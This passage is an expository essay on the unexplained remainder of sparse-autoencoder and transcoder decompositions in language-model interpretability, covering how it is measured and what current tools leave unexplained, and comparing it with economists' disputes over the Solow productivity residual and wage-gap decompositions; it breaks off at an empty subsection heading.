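# What the unexplained remainder of an interpretability decomposition tells us

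## What an interpretability decomposition leaves over, and how the leftover is measured

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and outputs a probability for every word that might come next. Nobody can read these lists directly, so researchers rewrite each one as a sum of simpler parts that a person can name, such as a part that stands for French text or for legal language. This sum is called a decomposition. It almost never matches the original list exactly, and the difference is called the remainder.

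Researchers disagree about what the remainder consists of and how much of a model's behaviour depends on it. The answer matters for safety because an auditor who finds nothing alarming in any named part of a model has still not checked the remainder.

### Rebuilding an activation from features

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, a typical activation has 4,096 numbers. Much of the work on decomposition concerns the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer (the standard design for language models) reads from and adds to.

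The numbers, each treated as a "neuron", usually can't be interpreted one at a time by noting which texts make them large, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is called superposition. A network represents far more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the same space. Each concept is therefore spread over many neurons, which also take part in many other concepts.

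A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a much longer list f(x), often with tens of thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and σ is a rule that sets small entries to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few entries that survive:

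SAE(x) = D f(x) + c

Each column of the matrix D is a direction in activation space. Together the columns form the dictionary. A single column is a feature, which ideally stands for one concept, and the matching entry of f(x) gives the strength of that feature on the token at hand. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ S(f(x))

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S is a penalty on activity, either the sum of the entries of f(x) or the number of nonzero entries, and λ sets its weight. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

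The remainder is what the reconstruction misses:

r(x) = x − SAE(x)

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this vector in its own right in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, and researchers still call it "dark matter" after that title.

A sparse dictionary almost always leaves a remainder. One of the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team's suite for its own models, has a dictionary of about 65,000 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, and it uses 50 features per token. Any 50 features span at most a 50-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional space, and a finite number of such subspaces cannot fill it. So the remainder is zero only when the activation happens to be exactly a combination of 50 or fewer dictionary features.

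The training loss pushes the same way. Suppose the features are orthogonal and S counts the active ones. Leaving out a feature of squared size s raises the error by s and lowers the penalty λS by λ, so the loss is lowest when every feature with s below λ is left out. If S instead sums the entries, even the features that are kept are underestimated, each by λ/2.

Treating each of the 4,096 original numbers as a feature leaves a remainder of zero, but it gives up sparsity and explains nothing. Adding the remainder back also makes a decomposition exact. The equation x = SAE(x) + r(x) is true by the definition of r(x), so it holds for a well-trained SAE, for a dictionary of random directions, and for a broken SAE that always outputs zero. An exact decomposition like this is useful because it keeps the model's output unchanged while researchers study the named parts, but its exactness is not evidence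 that those parts are right or sufficient.

### Transcoders, replacement models and error nodes

A transcoder approximates the computation of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), the block in each transformer layer that transforms the activation at each token separately. It reads the MLP's input and predicts its output through the same kind of sparse dictionary that an SAE uses, so its remainder is MLP(x) minus the prediction. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which builds a controlled testbed for these tools, points out that an SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce and needs only a sparse code for it, whereas a transcoder never receives its target and has to approximate the nonlinear function that produces it. Two common refinements are the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from input to output, and the cross-layer transcoder, which lets a feature at one layer contribute to the MLP outputs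 of that layer and all later ones.

Replacing a model's MLP blocks with transcoders gives a replacement model, which runs on named features wherever a block has been replaced. Small errors can accumulate because each transcoder after the first reads inputs that earlier ones have already altered. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore separates reconstruction, meaning how closely one transcoder matches one block, from replacement, meaning how closely the whole replacement model matches the original model's predictions. In its comparison, transcoders had a middling reconstruction error, but their replacement model's predictions differed substantially more from the original's than those of any method that kept a sparse selection of the model's own neurons.

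To trace why a model predicted a certain word, researchers draw a circuit diagram, a graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the predicted word, and whose edges show the direct effect of one node on another. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice of adding an error node at every layer and token position for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce there. With these nodes included, the graph gives the model's exact output. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher tracing a path back from the predicted word can't follow it past an error node. Anthropic, which developed these graphs, scores them by how much of the influence on the predicted word avoids error nodes.

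### Fraction of variance unexplained

The commonest measure of the remainder is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the average squared size of the remainder by the variance of the activations:

FVU = E‖x − SAE(x)‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E is the average over many tokens, and x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting x̄, and a bad enough SAE can score above 1. Many papers report variance explained instead, which is 1 − FVU.

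If activations average zero and consist of three features at right angles, with average squared sizes of 36, 9 and 1, their total variance is 46. An SAE whose dictionary contains only the first two features misses 1/46 of that variance, so its FVU is about 2%. It explains about 98% of the variance even though it lacks one of the three features. The FVU would be the same whether the missing feature was noise or controlled whether the model refuses a request. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* that FVU does not account for an error's effect on the model's downstream loss.

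Dividing by the total variance also makes the SAE look better than it is. Most of the 46 comes from a single feature, which is so large that any SAE will learn it. If we exclude that feature, the dictionary leaves 1 out of 10 unexplained, an FVU 4.6 times as high. In real models, one direction often holds an even larger share of the variance. These models contain "massive activations", a few enormous values that mainly steer the attention mechanism and may hardly depend on the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured ten models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along one direction. (For Gemma-2-2B the share is 78%, the same as in the toy.) When an SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, the FVU outside it is 1/(1 − w) times the reported FVU, where w is the direction's share of the variance. In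 Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, so the reported FVU understated that fraction by a factor of about 890.

Those SAEs were small, with only four times as many features as the activation has entries, so the 33% should not be taken as typical of the field. The factor applies more widely, because it follows from the shape of the activations and holds for any SAE that handles the big direction well. Among public suites, Delisle and Tan found a median factor of 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, compared with 1.02 to 1.05 for several older suites. For Qwen-Scope it was 98.8, but it fell to about 1.03 when they excluded the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme size, which the Qwen Team had also filtered out in training.

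The same effect can make a larger model look better explained than a smaller one. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, compared middle-layer SAEs with eight active features on two models from Pythia, a family of small open research models. Squared error per token was 44 in the 70-million-parameter model and 161 in the 410-million-parameter one. But the variance rose from 227 to 4,131, so the unexplained fraction fell from 19% to 4%.

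### Loss recovered

Another approach is to put the reconstruction into the running model in place of the original activation and see how much worse the model gets. The yardstick is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Papers often convert the result into a score called loss recovered, which compares the damage with that of an ablation, here the replacement of the whole activation by zeros:

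loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with deletion − original loss)

A score of 1 means the reconstruction preserves the original loss, and a score of 0 means it does no better than replacing the activations with zeros (*VASAE*, 2026).

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the model with the reconstruction has 3, and the model with the activation deleted has 13. The reconstruction raises the loss by 1, compared with 11 for deletion, so it scores 91%. Despite this high score, the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token falls from about 14% to about 5%. Developers multiply their training compute many times over for much smaller improvements than that difference. In 2024, OpenAI reported that when it replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, the loss matched that of a model trained with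 roughly a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

The problem is again the denominator. A loss of 13 is worse than that of a model that guesses uniformly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, which would be about 11.9. Measured against a crude predictor with a loss of 7, the same reconstruction would recover 80%, and against one with a loss of 4 it would recover 50%. Even a score of 99% against the baseline of 13 leaves the loss 0.11 higher than the original model's. In 2024 the post *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* put good SAEs at 80% to 99% against "a generous baseline of zero ablation", and added that a score of 80% already means the performance of a much smaller model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of how safety behaviour and language identity mix inside models, still treats values close to 1 as a sign of near-lossless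 reconstruction, which the worked example shows to be too generous.

Different papers may compute the score with different formulas. The February research log divides the increase in loss by the original loss, which turns the 91% of the example into 50%. Scores can also exceed 100%. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 1.03 for its own method because the model predicted better with the reconstruction than with its own activations. Better predictions are still a change in the model's behavior, so a perfect score does not establish that the reconstruction is faithful. McDougall and colleagues and He and colleagues both use the plain increase in loss, which at least avoids the arbitrary baseline.

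FVU and loss can also respond differently to the same change. When He and colleagues raised the number of active features in their SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B from 80 to 160, the variance explained hardly changed, but the damage to the model's predictions generally shrank.

### How large remainders are in current tools

Much recent work uses public suites of SAEs because training one's own is expensive. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the 262,000-feature versions with 30 to 60 active features for most users. Qwen-Scope followed in May 2026.

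Some of the most useful figures come from three papers that had to check these tools before relying on them. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) studies how models choose the language they answer in, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (2026) studies medical questions, and *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) studies written reasoning. The table lists their figures alongside those of Zhuo and colleagues for transcoders.

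| Tool | Model | Left unexplained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, 262,000 features | Gemma 3 4B | 4–10% | *Language Defaults Before Content* |
| Gemma Scope 2, 16,000 features | Gemma 3 4B and 12B | about 14% | *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* |
| Qwen-Scope, 50 active | Qwen3.5-9B | 27–55% | *Language Defaults Before Content* |
| Qwen-Scope, 100 active | Qwen3-8B, layer 31 | about 34% | *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* |
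| Llama Scope (2024), 50 active | Llama 3.1 8B | 45–74% | *Language Defaults Before Content* |
| SAE on logic questions | Qwen3-1.7B | under 10% at most layers | *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 360 active over 36 layers | Qwen3-8B | 27% on average | Zhuo and colleagues |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since the papers sample different texts, layers and token positions, but the differences are large enough to matter in practice. *Language Defaults Before Content* could not reproduce part of its Gemma analysis with Qwen-Scope, which it attributed to the poorer reconstruction, and it omitted two of its tests for Llama. The figures for Gemma Scope 2 also need the correction for the dominant direction. If the median factor of 2.1 held for the 14% entry, about 29% would remain unexplained outside that direction.

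Averages over layers also hide large differences between them. Zhuo and colleagues trained transcoders with the same number of active features at every layer. These left 5% to 12% unexplained in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. Allowing more active features at the harder layers and fewer elsewhere lowered the worst figures by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Extreme activations don't account for these results, because the researchers had discarded such activations beforehand.

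Figures for loss are harder to compare because they depend heavily on how long the SAE trained. In the February research log, middle-layer SAEs with 32 active features raised the loss of the two Pythia models by 27% and 29% after 10 million tokens of training, but by only 10% and 8% after 100 million. The log's most striking result was a 76% rise in loss from an SAE that explained 96% of the variance. That SAE had the shorter training and only eight active features, and the log's author warns that undertraining accounts for part of the rise. The length of the test text also matters. The 2024 post on reconstructed activations tested GPT-2 SAEs that had trained on 128-token passages, and their errors rose sharply on longer ones.

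The size of the remainder is reproducible. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports eight training runs in which the FVU stayed between 0.1128 and 0.1131 at one layer and between 0.1543 and 0.1559 at the next. The features are less stable. In the five models where Delisle and Tan found the effect of the dominant direction strongest, only 47% to 63% of an SAE's features reappeared after retraining from a different random start. Two SAEs can therefore leave the same share of an activation unexplained but divide the explained part into different features.

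## What economists made of their own residuals

Economists have had a similar unexplained remainder since the 1950s. When they subtract the contributions of extra labour and capital from a country's growth, much of the growth remains. They call this remainder the residual, which is unrelated to a transformer's residual stream. In the early estimates, it was larger than the part they could explain. Over the following decades, economists interpreted it as technical progress, bad measurement, a symptom of monopoly and an artefact of bookkeeping.

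### How to compute the residual

Suppose a country's output Y depends on its capital K (machines, buildings and so on), its labour L in hours, and a term A that scales what the two can produce together:

Y = A · F(K, L)

F is the production function, the rule that links inputs to output. A rises when the same machines and the same hours yield more than before. If g stands for a yearly growth rate, differentiating this equation gives

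g(Y) = g(A) + e_K · g(K) + e_L · g(L)

where e_K is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1%, and e_L is the same for labour. Nobody can observe these two numbers, which economists call elasticities. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, explains how Robert Solow of MIT got round the difficulty in 1957. If firms compete with one another, they hire until an extra hour of work brings in exactly what it costs. The wage w then equals the output price p times the extra output from one more hour, and it follows that

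e_L = wL / pY

The right-hand side is labour's share of national income, which anyone can look up. The same argument makes e_K equal to capital's share. With these shares, s_L and s_K, in place of the elasticities, the unknown g(A) is whatever is left:

residual = g(Y) − s_K · g(K) − s_L · g(L)

If output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and the capital share is 0.3, then capital accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points of output growth and labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The residual is the other 1.1 points, more than a third of the total. Economists also call the residual the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined.

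Any figures for capital and labour, however wrong, leave a residual that makes the account add up, just as any SAE leaves a remainder that makes its decomposition exact. To read the 1.1 points as growth in A, an economist has to assume that a whole economy has a production function, that its firms compete, and that the figures for output and inputs are right. Critics later challenged all three assumptions.

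### Ignorance or technical change

Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870*, compared the American economy of 1869–78 with that of 1944–53. Output per head had roughly quadrupled. Capital per head had tripled, but hours worked per head had fallen slightly. When he weighted the two by their income shares in the 1920s, total input per head had risen by only 14%, so output per unit of input must have risen by about 250%. He checked whether the choice of weights explained this result by using weights from the 1870s instead, and productivity still rose much more than input, by 175% compared with 44%.

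He found the result sobering and called it "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth. He also suspected that the residual was too large. His figures counted an hour of a teenager's work the same as an hour of a skilled adult's, and his measure of capital left out spending on health, education, training and research. A larger economy may also produce more per unit of input simply because it is larger, in which case some of the apparent productivity gain came from growth in the inputs. He still expected a huge area to stay unexplained after every correction.

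Solow's paper, *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*, came out the next year with a similar residual but a different interpretation. Output per hour in the non-farm economy had about doubled between 1909 and 1949. Solow attributed an eighth of the increase to capital and seven eighths to technical change. The case for his interpretation is that he had a theory of what the residual measured. Abramovitz had divided one index by another, whereas Solow started from a production function and proved that, under stated assumptions, the residual equals the rate at which the function shifts. He didn't need to know the function's shape, because he could infer its slope at the economy's actual position from prices.

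Solow used "technical change" as shorthand for any shift of the production function, including one that came from a better-educated workforce. Many of his readers took the term more literally. Hulten warns that the shift term generally isn't equivalent to technical change. It also moves with worker effort and with the way a society organises production, and it leaves out innovations that firms paid for, since researchers' wages and laboratory costs are already counted as inputs. Griliches (1994) writes in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* that the pioneers knew large residuals were an embarrassment, but by attributing them to technical change, they began using what they could not explain as a way to measure it.

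### An attempt to measure the residual away

Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, proposed that the residual, which economists call productivity growth, would be negligible if output and inputs were measured accurately. They reasoned that most things that raise output have a cost and so should be counted as inputs, and that a large residual therefore suggests the accountant has missed an input or priced one wrongly. They also argued that renaming the residual "technical progress" or "advance of knowledge" does not explain the growth.

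Jorgenson and Griliches tested this on the American private economy from 1945 to 1965. By conventional measures, output grew by 3.49% a year, and 1.60 percentage points of that growth were left as a residual. They then removed what they regarded as errors, one at a time.

| Figures after each correction | Residual (points a year) | Share of output growth that inputs explain |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional figures | 1.60 | 52.4% |
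| Combine goods and inputs by their changing shares of total value | 1.49 | 54.3% |
| Use better price indexes for buildings and equipment | 1.41 | 61.0% |
| Count how intensively capital and labour are used | 0.96 | 71.6% |
| Weight types of capital by yearly cost of use | 0.58 | 82.7% |
| Weight workers by the pay that goes with their schooling | 0.10 | 96.7% |

The price correction shows how a flawed price index can create a residual. Statisticians estimated how much the country had built by dividing construction spending by a price index. For most structures, that index tracked the cost of wages and materials, so it did not reflect builders' growing ability to do more with both. Between 1947 and 1959 the official index rose by 50%, while an index of what finished structures cost rose by 26%. The accounts had therefore recorded too few new buildings. Correcting this raised measured output,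 because new buildings are part of output, but it also raised measured capital, because firms use those buildings. Capital's share of income was larger than investment's share of output, so the correction raised inputs more than output and the residual fell.

Jorgenson and Griliches next needed to know how many hours a day machines ran. The best data they had covered electric motors in factories, and they assumed that all other capital had followed the same trend. They measured labour by hours worked instead of the number of workers, and adjusted for people working less intensely when their hours are long.

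Economists reweight capital by the yearly cost of using each asset, which is its price times the sum of the rate of return and the rate at which it wears out, less any gain in its value. With a 10% return and no gain in value, a million-dollar building that wears out at 3% a year costs its owner $130,000 a year, and a million-dollar machine that wears out at 15% costs $250,000. The machine therefore has to contribute almost twice as much to production to be worth having. An index that adds up purchase prices counts the two equally, so it understates the growth of capital whenever firms shift towards short-lived equipment.

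The last correction uses wages in the same way. In 1959 men with four years of college earned about 1.6 times the average, and men with no more than four years of school earned half the average. As the workforce became better educated, a plain count of hours increasingly understated the labour that went into production.

Jorgenson and Griliches accepted that corrections like these can easily become circular. If an economist estimates the improvement in machines from the residual itself and then adds it to capital, the residual vanishes by definition. They therefore required independent evidence for every correction, such as relative wages, which employers set without reference to the residual. They thought that people have to pay for new knowledge much as they pay for new machines, and that the return on it is probably comparable. They did not conclude that knowledge was unimportant.

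However, the near-zero figure depended on the starting year. When they started from 1953 instead of 1945, the same corrections reduced the residual only from 2.12 points to 0.72. They also called the use of long-term trends in utilisation the study's most serious weakness.

### Denison's audit

Edward Denison of the Brookings Institution had estimated productivity growth at 1.37 percentage points a year for 1950–62, while Jorgenson and Griliches had estimated 0.10 for 1945–65. In *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969), Denison compared both sets of calculations to find the source of the difference.

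Part of the gap came from the choice of period. Their own series gave a residual of 0.30 points a year for Denison's years, and 0.74 for a period starting in 1948, when wartime price controls no longer distorted the figures. Their residual was 0.01 points a year from 1950 to 1961 and 2.01 from 1961 to 1965, a change that is hard to reconcile with any steady process. After Denison adjusted for the dates, differences in what each side counted as output or input, and some new data, a gap of 1.01 points remained.

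More than half of that, 0.58 points, came from the electric motors. Jorgenson and Griliches had applied the factory trend to all capital and land, including houses and the land under them. Denison saw no reason to think that Americans were using their houses for more hours a day. Even if they had been, the national accounts would not have recorded any extra output, so the extra use could not have explained any measured growth. He thought increased use of capital could account for at most 0.02 or 0.03 points. The two sides agreed almost exactly on education, both finding that it raised the quality of labour by 0.75% a year. Denison listed another 0.33 points of the gap as "other differences", a figure he obtained as a residual.

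Denison's criticism of the motors is convincing. According to Ramey (2021), in *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity*, Jorgenson and Griliches had revised their study by 1972, moving closer to Denison's position and attributing much more of growth to productivity, though the two sides still disagreed about capital. Two decades later Griliches, who had co-written the original hypothesis, described a consensus that measurement errors may matter a good deal but cannot explain the residual away.

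Denison also broke down his residual. He thought it could contain new knowledge, the faster spread of old knowledge, economies of scale, a better allocation of workers and capital, weaker restrictive practices, changes in public services, swings in demand, and anything he had failed to measure, such as how hard people work. He then estimated several of these separately. *The Search for the Sources of Growth* (Abramovitz, 1993) reports that, for 1929 to 1982, a crude calculation from Denison's tables left 83% of the growth in output per worker unexplained, and Denison's refinements reduced this to 44%. Denison called the remainder the advance of knowledge, "not elsewhere classified".

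Jorgenson and Griliches were wrong about the size of the residual but right that it depends on mundane choices about data. Until 1986, American statisticians treated the price of a computer as constant, although computers were getting far better every year. Then they adopted an index that fell by about 15% a year or more. Griliches notes that this change produced about a third of the apparent recovery of manufacturing productivity in the 1980s. It also made computers such an outlier that they distorted research on the causes of productivity. When he related productivity growth to research spending across 143 industries for 1973–89, the estimated return to research was 36% with the computer industry included and 13% without it.

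### Market power and the business cycle

Robert Hall of Stanford attacked the step in which income shares stand in for elasticities. That step needs competition. A firm with market power charges more than its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, so the wage bill is a smaller fraction of its revenue than labour's real contribution would warrant. Suppose price is m times marginal cost. Labour's elasticity is then m · s_L instead of s_L, and if doubling both inputs still doubles output, the computed residual becomes

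residual = g(A) + (m − 1) · s_L · (g(L) − g(K))

If prices are 20% above marginal cost and the labour share is 0.7, a boom in which hours grow 3 points faster than capital adds 0.2 × 0.7 × 3 = 0.42 points to the residual without any technical change. In a slump the same term turns negative. Economies of scale have a similar effect, because output grows faster than inputs whenever inputs grow. Hall pointed out that technical change should not depend on military spending or on which party holds the White House, and in papers of 1988 and 1990 he found that the measured residual failed tests of this kind. Hulten concedes that Solow's method cannot avoid the problem, because the method is so parsimonious precisely because it uses prices in place of marginal products.

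This matters less for growth over forty years than for movements from one quarter to the next. Edward Prescott's *Theory Ahead of Business Cycle Measurement* (1986) treated the residual's short-run movements as shocks to technology. He built a model economy in which people decide how much to work and save, and when he gave it shocks as large as those he had measured, it produced booms and slumps much like those of the American economy. He concluded that technology shocks account for more than half of the fluctuations since the war. The argument was attractive because he took the size of the shocks from a separate calculation instead of choosing it to make the model fit, and because the model came this close without monetary policy or market failures.

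Lawrence Summers replied in the same year that nobody could say what these shocks were. The residual falls in recessions, so Prescott's reading implies that the country periodically gets worse at making things, and there was no independent evidence that it does. The residual could also fall because firms are reluctant to lose trained staff and keep them on the payroll with little to do when orders drop. Recorded hours then fall by less than actual work, which lowers output per recorded hour even though technology stays the same. Charles Evans reported in 1992 that past changes in money, interest rates and government spending help to predict the residual, and he attributed between a quarter and a half of its variance to changes in demand.

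Prescott could answer that a residual that is only partly contaminated may still contain large technology shocks, and Evans's estimates allow for that. But Prescott built his theory on the cyclical component of the residual, which Jorgenson and Griliches had singled out in 1967 as the least reliable. Their data on utilisation captured only the long-run trend, so cyclical changes in work intensity stayed in the residual.

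### The accounting-identity critique

A more radical objection is that the residual would look much the same if there were no production function at all. Felipe and McCombie (2024), in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"*, derive it from bookkeeping. National accounts define the value of output V as the sum of what labour and capital receive:

V = wL + rK

Here w is the average wage and r the average profit per unit of capital. This is true by definition, whatever the technology and however much monopoly there is. In growth rates it becomes

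g(V) = s_L · (g(w) + g(L)) + s_K · (g(r) + g(K))

Moving the two quantity terms to the left gives the residual:

g(V) − s_L · g(L) − s_K · g(K) = s_L · g(w) + s_K · g(r)

So the residual equals the weighted sum of the growth rates of wages and profit rates. In the earlier example, if the shares stay constant while output grows by 3%, total wages and total profits must each grow by 3%. With 1% more labour, the wage rises by 2%. With 4% more capital, the profit rate falls by 1%. The weighted sum is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, the same residual as before, calculated without any reference to technology.

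Felipe and McCombie conclude that the residual at best measures changes in how income is distributed, unless someone can first show that an aggregate production function exists, which they doubt anyone can do. Franklin Fisher spent years studying when the production functions of many firms can be combined into one for the whole economy, and found the conditions so strict that no real economy would meet them. Hulten, who defends the residual, also accepts that every plant would essentially need the same production function, up to a constant multiplier.

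Economists had long been reassured by how well production functions fit the data. Anwar Shaikh ridiculed this in 1974. He invented an economy whose data points traced the word HUMBUG, gave it the same profit shares that Solow had used, and applied Solow's procedure. A standard production function fitted almost perfectly. Solow replied that he had fitted such a function to the Humbug data directly, with technology improving at a steady rate, and that it had explained only about 0.5% of the variation (an R² of 0.005). If real data behaved like that, he wrote, nobody would be having the discussion. Shaikh responded in 1980 that a steady trend was a poor stand-in for the growth of wages and profits. He replaced it with a wavy function of time that had more than a dozen adjustable constants, and again got a close fit.

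With enough freedom in the path of A, a production function will fit even data points that spell the word HUMBUG, so a good fit that relies on such freedom is no evidence for the function. But Solow was right to ask whether real data need that much freedom. In 1971 Fisher simulated economies in which he knew that no aggregate production function existed, and a simple one still fitted them well as long as labour's share of income was roughly constant. A production function can therefore fit closely even when its form is wrong and the trend in A isn't contrived.

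It is less clear that the identity makes the residual meaningless. Jorgenson and Griliches had printed the same equation in 1967 and showed that one can compute productivity growth from either quantities or prices and get the same answer. Both camps accept the algebra, but they disagree about whether competition and a well-behaved production function are close enough to the truth for wage growth to reflect growth in what workers can produce. The critics' strongest point is that neither the identity nor the residual can settle this, so evidence for the technological reading has to come from somewhere else.

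Felipe and McCombie go further and call Solow's large residual self-evident. They show that if the profit rate and the income shares are constant, the residual has to be about 70% to 75% of the growth in output per worker. But whether the profit rate is constant depends on the economy and the period. In the example, where capital grew quickly and the profit rate fell, the residual is only 55% of that growth. The identity limits how the figures can fit together, but it doesn't determine the size of the residual.

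### The unexplained part of a pay gap

Labour economists face the same problem of interpretation with higher political stakes. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently proposed a way to divide the pay gap between two groups, such as men and women. An economist first estimates how pay depends on characteristics like education and experience, separately for each group. If W is the average logarithm of the wage, X the average characteristics and b the estimated reward for each characteristic (with a constant included in the list), then

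W_m − W_f = (X_m − X_f) · b_m + X_f · (b_m − b_f)

The left-hand product is the explained part, the gap that would exist if employers rewarded women's characteristics at men's rates. The right-hand product is the unexplained part, which comes from different rewards for the same characteristics.

Suppose wages depend only on experience, men have 20 years of it and women 15, and each year adds 0.020 to a man's log wage but 0.015 to a woman's. With the same starting pay, the gap is 0.400 − 0.225 = 0.175. If we value the five-year difference in experience at the men's rate, the explained part is 5 × 0.020 = 0.100 and the unexplained part is 15 × 0.005 = 0.075, or 43% of the gap. If we value it at the women's rate, the explained part is 5 × 0.015 = 0.075 and the unexplained part is 20 × 0.005 = 0.100, or 57%. There is no reason in the data to prefer either rate.

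The unexplained part of a wage gap, often treated as a measure of discrimination, can overstate it when the list of workers' characteristics omits something that employers pay for. Derek Neal and William Johnson studied the gap between young black and white Americans in *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences* (1996). When they accounted for scores on a skills test that the workers had taken as teenagers, before most of them had entered the job market, the gap in log wages fell from about 0.24 to about 0.07 among men and disappeared among women. This suggests that much of what had looked like unequal treatment by employers had arisen earlier. Discrimination elsewhere in society could still have contributed, since worse schools and poorer neighbourhoods may be why the scores differed.

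The unexplained part can also understate discrimination when discrimination has shaped one of the factors being controlled for. Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn, in *The Gender Wage Gap* (2017), found that American women earned about 79% of men's hourly pay in 2010. Controlling for education, experience, region and race left about 85% of the gap unexplained. Adding occupation, industry and union membership reduced this to about 38%. But if employers keep women out of well-paid occupations, controlling for occupation moves that effect of discrimination into the explained part. So discrimination may still contribute to the more than half of the gap that the full set of controls accounts for statistically.

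### What carries over to neural networks

A residual depends on the list of inputs as much as on the thing being studied. The residual changed when Jorgenson and Griliches reweighted machines in their analysis of the American economy, and when Blau and Kahn added occupation to their analysis of women's pay, although the economy and the pay stayed the same. An SAE's dictionary serves as a similar list. A larger dictionary, or one that allows more active features, usually leaves a smaller remainder of the same activation, so a claim about "the unexplained part of the model" is incomplete unless it specifies the dictionary.

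Naming a residual does not explain it. "Technical change" made the productivity residual sound like a discovery, and "dark matter", "noise" and "error node" can do the same for the remainder of an interpretability decomposition. Jorgenson and Griliches's demand for fresh evidence is a good standard to borrow, though it is harder to meet for SAEs than for growth accounts. The weights in a growth account come from wages and prices, which nobody chose to make the residual small, whereas an SAE's features are trained to do that. One would therefore expect the remainder to shrink when features are added, whether or not the new features mean anything, so evidence that they do has to come from another test.

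The productivity residual is also a mixture. Hulten divides it into things economists want to measure, such as new technology and better organisation, and things they don't, such as measurement error, omitted variables, faulty aggregation and misspecification (using a model whose form cannot express the process behind the data). Most contributors to the dispute correctly identified some component but mistook it for the whole. This is a reason to be wary of any single account of an SAE's remainder.

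Abramovitz added in 1993 that subtraction measures each cause's contribution correctly only if the causes work independently. In his figures for 1855 to 1890, capital accounts for two thirds of the growth in output per hour, and productivity for only 0.36 points a year. He did not believe that technology had mattered so little in the age of railways and steel. The new methods of the time needed a lot of machinery, so technical progress led firms to invest, and the resulting growth was counted as capital's contribution. He therefore thought the residual understated economists' ignorance, because they had also attributed some of the growth they counted as explained to the wrong cause.

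Researchers can misread networks in the same way. Suppose a later layer responds only when a certain feature and a certain pattern in the remainder are both present. Deleting either one eliminates the response, so a researcher who tests them separately will attribute the whole response to each. A researcher who tests only the feature will report that it fully accounts for the response.

In other respects interpretability researchers are much better off. They can read every activation exactly, so none of the remainder comes from mismeasured data, which was the subject of half the economists' dispute. They also have far more data, since the productivity residual is one number a year for a whole country, while the remainder of a model like Qwen3-8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token at every layer. Researchers can also produce as many examples as their computing time allows.

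Interpretability researchers' main advantage over economists is that they can rerun the experiment. Summers and Prescott could not replay a recession with technology held fixed to see whether output still fell. A researcher can run a network on the same text with and without the remainder, or swap the remainders of two different texts, and see how the network's output changes. This makes it possible to measure how much the output depends on the remainder, rather than leaving that to interpretation. However, deleting part of a network's activity may put it in a state that never occurs in normal use, and showing that the remainder affects an answer does not show what the remainder represents.

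Economists have one advantage over interpretability researchers because Solow could state the conditions under which his residual would equal a definite quantity, so his critics knew which conditions to attack. Interpretability has no comparably established theory linking the remainder of a trained SAE to a definite property of the network. Researchers have proposed several accounts of what the remainder is and are still working out which observations would distinguish them.

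## The view that the remainder is features not yet found

The simplest account of the remainder is that current dictionaries have too few features. On this view, the model represents each concept with its own direction, as an SAE assumes, and the remainder is mostly the sum of directions too rare or too faint for any dictionary to have included so far. Jorgenson and Griliches similarly proposed that the productivity residual would nearly vanish once economists counted every input.

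### Coffee shops and dark matter

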